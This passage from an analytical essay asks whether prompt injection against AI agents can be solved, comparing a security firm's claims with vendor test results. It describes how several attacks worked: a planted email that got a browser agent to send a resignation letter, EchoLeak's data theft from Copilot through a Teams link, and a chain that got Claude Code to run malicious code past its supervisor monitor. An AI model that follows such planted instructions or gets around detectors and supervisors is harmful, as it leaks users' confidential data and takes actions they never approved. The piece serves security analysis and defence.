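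Anthropic published these figures to justify making the supervisor the default, and people may be more careful with their own projects than in a paid study, but these caveats don't easily explain the decline within a session. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to examine some decisions. This suggests asking users for approval rarely, and only when much is at stake. Tallam and Miller propose something similar for CaMeL: harmless reading needs no confirmation, changes to the user's own files need a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and sending email or money needs multi-factor approval.

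### Testing, guardrails and monitoring

By 2026, sequire was presenting AI security as a continuous cycle, "not a one-time fix" in Masloh's words. A company first works out what it has to protect and which attacks are plausible. It then tests the system against those attacks before every change, checks inputs and outputs while the system runs, and logs what happens so that it can respond to incidents. Masloh argues that attackers can phrase the same attack in a thousand ways, so passing a test shows only that the tested inputs were safe that day.

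This fits Endres's advice in 2024 to test applications thoroughly, but the guardrails Masloh recommends include pattern filters and LLM judges, which are similar to the supervisor LLM on Endres's list. These guardrails can stop simple attacks, and logs can help a company notice some of those that get through, but neither gives the kind of guarantee that CaMeL does. Masloh's slides don't mention the LLM operating system, so it is unclear whether sequire finished the solution Endres had announced.

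## How does his position compare with what vendors claim?

The 2023 disclosure is the only recorded direct exchange between Endres and an AI company. This section therefore compares his 2024 slides with statements that AI companies made for other purposes, mostly after the slides.

In 2023, Microsoft mentioned filtering malicious prompts, and OpenAI mentioned active research. Neither promised or ruled out a cure. OpenAI has since become more pessimistic. Its 2025 article about its AI browser, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI still expects to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive, whereas Endres writes that no effective countermeasures exist.

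Microsoft and OpenAI have fixed particular attacks, and OpenAI and Anthropic report low attack success rates. None of the three has officially claimed to have solved prompt injection, though two Anthropic employees have come close. Endres does not dispute that particular attacks can be fixed, and low success rates contradict him only if a countermeasure can be effective without being reliable.

### Repaired attacks

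OpenAI's article describes one such repair, in which the company trained a language model to attack its browser agent. The model writes an injection, tests it in a simulator, reads the simulated agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before settling on a final version. In one attack it found, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter.

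OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all users of the browser. But it still advises them to stay logged out of websites where possible and to avoid broad requests such as "take whatever action is needed". The company evidently doesn't expect the new version to stop every future attack.

EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a clearer case because it got past defences that were already in place. Kohlrausch and Keil explain how it worked. Copilot indexes a company's emails to answer questions about them. An outsider could send an employee an email with planted instructions and wait for a question that made Copilot retrieve that email. Copilot then looked up confidential data and added it to a web address in its answer, which carried the data out of the company.

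Microsoft already had a detector for injected instructions and a block on external links. The injected instructions got past the detector because they seemed to be written for the human reader, and the link got past the block because it went through an address belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat service.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The fix protects customers from EchoLeak, but Copilot still has to read strangers' emails to answer questions about them, so another attacker can look for different wording and another way to get data out. Kohlrausch and Keil presented the case in January 2026, after the fix, and concluded that the underlying problem very probably can't be solved in principle. This is their professional judgement rather than a proof, but it is close to Endres's view.

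### How low are the success rates?

The best comparison between companies comes from Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems. It holds public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and builds a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. The attacks aim at serious harm, such as stealing data or transferring money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both give the estimated probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

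| Model | Who published the figure | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Anthropic | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

The ranking is approximate. The two companies report on slightly different sets of attacks (1,804 and 1,810). Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special safeguards against prompt injection, but tested Astra with safeguards. The Gemini figure comes from a competitor, not from Google. The models also change quickly. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

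Improvement within each company is easier to interpret. On OpenAI's test of indirect attacks, the success rate fell from 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 percent for Astra. OpenAI produces these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models, so the result partly measures resistance to attacks like those used in training. But training can evidently reduce a known weakness by a lot. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), a technique called "Fake Chain-of-Thought" succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against the older GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent against Sol.

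The success rate also depends on the task and the attacker. Within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 percent of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, in 0.3 percent when it wrote code, and never when it used other tools.

The coding result looks much worse when the attacker has more freedom. Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to improve its attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. With Anthropic's detectors on, 2.05 percent of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

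Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task they will attack. It also warns that fixed collections of known attacks can create a false sense of security, a warning that also applies to its own most impressive figure. Nasr and colleagues exposed the same weakness with their adapted attacks.

### No successes in 720 attempts

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscriptions. Auto mode combines Claude Code's supervisor LLM with detectors for injected text.

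Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand. It reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attacks were not harmless, since 5.83 percent of them worked against GPT-5.6 Sol in the corresponding mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

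The result provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the 0.09 percent success rate without safeguards amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left almost nothing for auto mode to stop. The attacks were also tuned to an older model, so the test doesn't show how well attacks adapted to the newer models or to auto mode would work.

Anthropic's announcement also describes a harder test of the supervisor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. The supervisor missed 12 percent of the attacks at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it in response. Anthropic points out that these attacks were designed to find the supervisor's weaknesses, so 7 percent isn't its error rate in normal use.

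Anthropic's staff came closest to claiming that the problem is solved. Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, as saying before the results appeared that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu also made the more modest claim that the risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote afterwards that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is the combination of confidential data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which makes an agent especially dangerous.

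Anthropic is more careful in its article. It says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people still review important changes to production systems themselves. Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Rehberger's result and Anthropic's reply

Later that month, Johann Rehberger, whose attacks on ChatGPT had appeared in the 2023 Black Hat slides, published a chain of steps that got Claude Code to run malicious code in auto mode. He tested three variants five times each. Two worked in three runs and the third in four, according to Cornelißen's *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (2026). Two weeks earlier, another researcher, known as veganmosfet, had reported six successes in ten trials with a different method.

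The widely repeated figure of 80 percent comes from four successes in five runs, so the true rate for that variant could be anywhere between about 28 and 99 percent. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger warned that the samples were small and didn't give a general success rate. But even the lowest plausible rate is far above zero, so auto mode has a gap that the 72 scenarios didn't cover.

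Auto mode even made matters worse in a few runs. The supervisor allowed the command that started the malicious process, and when Claude detected the process and tried to stop it, the supervisor blocked that command.

It is less clear that Rehberger's chain counts as prompt injection. A commenter on the programming forum Lobsters objected that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison (2026) accepted this and called the chain a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings lead to the harm. An attack that gives no instructions isn't evidence for Endres's diagnosis, and it doesn't refute the result from Trajectory Labs, which tested a different kind of attack. But the chain does show that "no successful prompt injections" doesn't mean an agent is safe to leave unattended.

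According to Cornelißen, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "informative" and replied that the behaviour was intended. In Anthropic's view, auto mode is a convenience feature whose supervisor provides best-effort protection but is not a security boundary, which has to come from operating system isolation and network access controls.

This reply is in tension with the remark about mitigating every attack, but it closely resembles Endres's 2024 proposal to place the model inside a secure environment with limited rights. Anthropic and Endres largely agree on where a guarantee would have to come from.

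### What a thousand attempts would do

Even for the attacks that Trajectory Labs did test, zero successes don't mean that the success rate is zero. Suppose every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*. The probability of 720 failures in a row is then:

(1 − p)^720

This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.4 percent, so the test rules out a success rate above that for each model, with the usual 95 percent confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar outcomes. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 4 percent.

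If 0.4 percent of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.996^1000) of succeeding at least once. At 4 percent, a hundred attempts give the same chance. These are the highest rates compatible with the test, and the true rate may be much lower. At 0.01 percent, a thousand attempts would give only about a 10 percent chance.

Endres's colleague Masloh said in the 2026 talk for sequire that a defender has to hold every time, while an attacker needs only one success. Masloh gave the example of an agent that completes a task in seven out of ten runs. Over three runs, it has a 97.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once but a 34.3 percent chance of succeeding all three times. A company that reports the average success rate of single attacks leaves out the number of attempts, which matters just as much.

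Repeated attempts do help attackers in measured results, though less than this simple calculation suggests. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If the attempts had been independent, about 20 would have been enough for a 98 percent chance of success.

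The results from Shade show the same pattern. Its attempts succeeded 2.05 percent of the time. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario should have broken almost all of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke 18. Some situations are evidently much easier to attack than others. Users in the harder situations are safer, but they have no easy way of knowing whether theirs is one of them.

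The same dependence can also help an attacker. Anthropic's system card gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. The attempts aren't independent, because the text is the same each time and the model may be too. The email may fail in nearly every inbox, but if it works in one, it may well work in many others.

### Is "harder to attack" good enough?

The vendors have a reasonable case for treating security as a matter of degree. On OpenAI's test, an attacker would have needed about 27 attempts on average for one success against GPT-5.6 Sol and about 480 against Astra, if the attempts were independent. Each failed attempt takes time and may alert the defender. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent.

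Most other software security works the same way. Email providers don't catch every fraudulent message and banks don't stop every fraudulent payment, but people use both because the remaining losses are tolerable. Endres's advice to balance cost, risk and usefulness also implies that some risk will remain.

The argument is strongest when attackers have to pay for each attempt and a success does little damage, but it is much weaker when they can send the same text to thousands of people or when one success exposes a company's confidential files. A low rate of successful attacks that is acceptable for an assistant that summarizes public web pages may be unacceptable for one that can transfer money.

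### Who profits from which answer?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents, and customers will let an agent work unattended only if they trust it. Anthropic advertises the benefit of unattended work in its article on auto mode, reporting that users at businesses that adopted the mode completed about 25 percent more code changes. Anthropic also chose and paid for the Trajectory Labs test, in which it got a perfect score and its competitor did worse.

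sequire's interest runs the other way, because a security company gains customers when they believe that AI products are unsafe without outside help. Masloh's slides advertise that sequire named the problem and is "part of its solution". They also link the company's product plans to its research and include a recommendation from a security expert at Atruvia, a German IT company. Endres manages this business, so his verdict on countermeasures is not a neutral observer's either.

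Admissions against a company's own interest deserve more weight. OpenAI has told users of its browser that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and Anthropic has published that an attacker broke 18 of 40 scenarios with the company's detectors switched on. Both admissions support Endres's view that the weakness persists, but not his stronger statement that nothing effective can be done about it.
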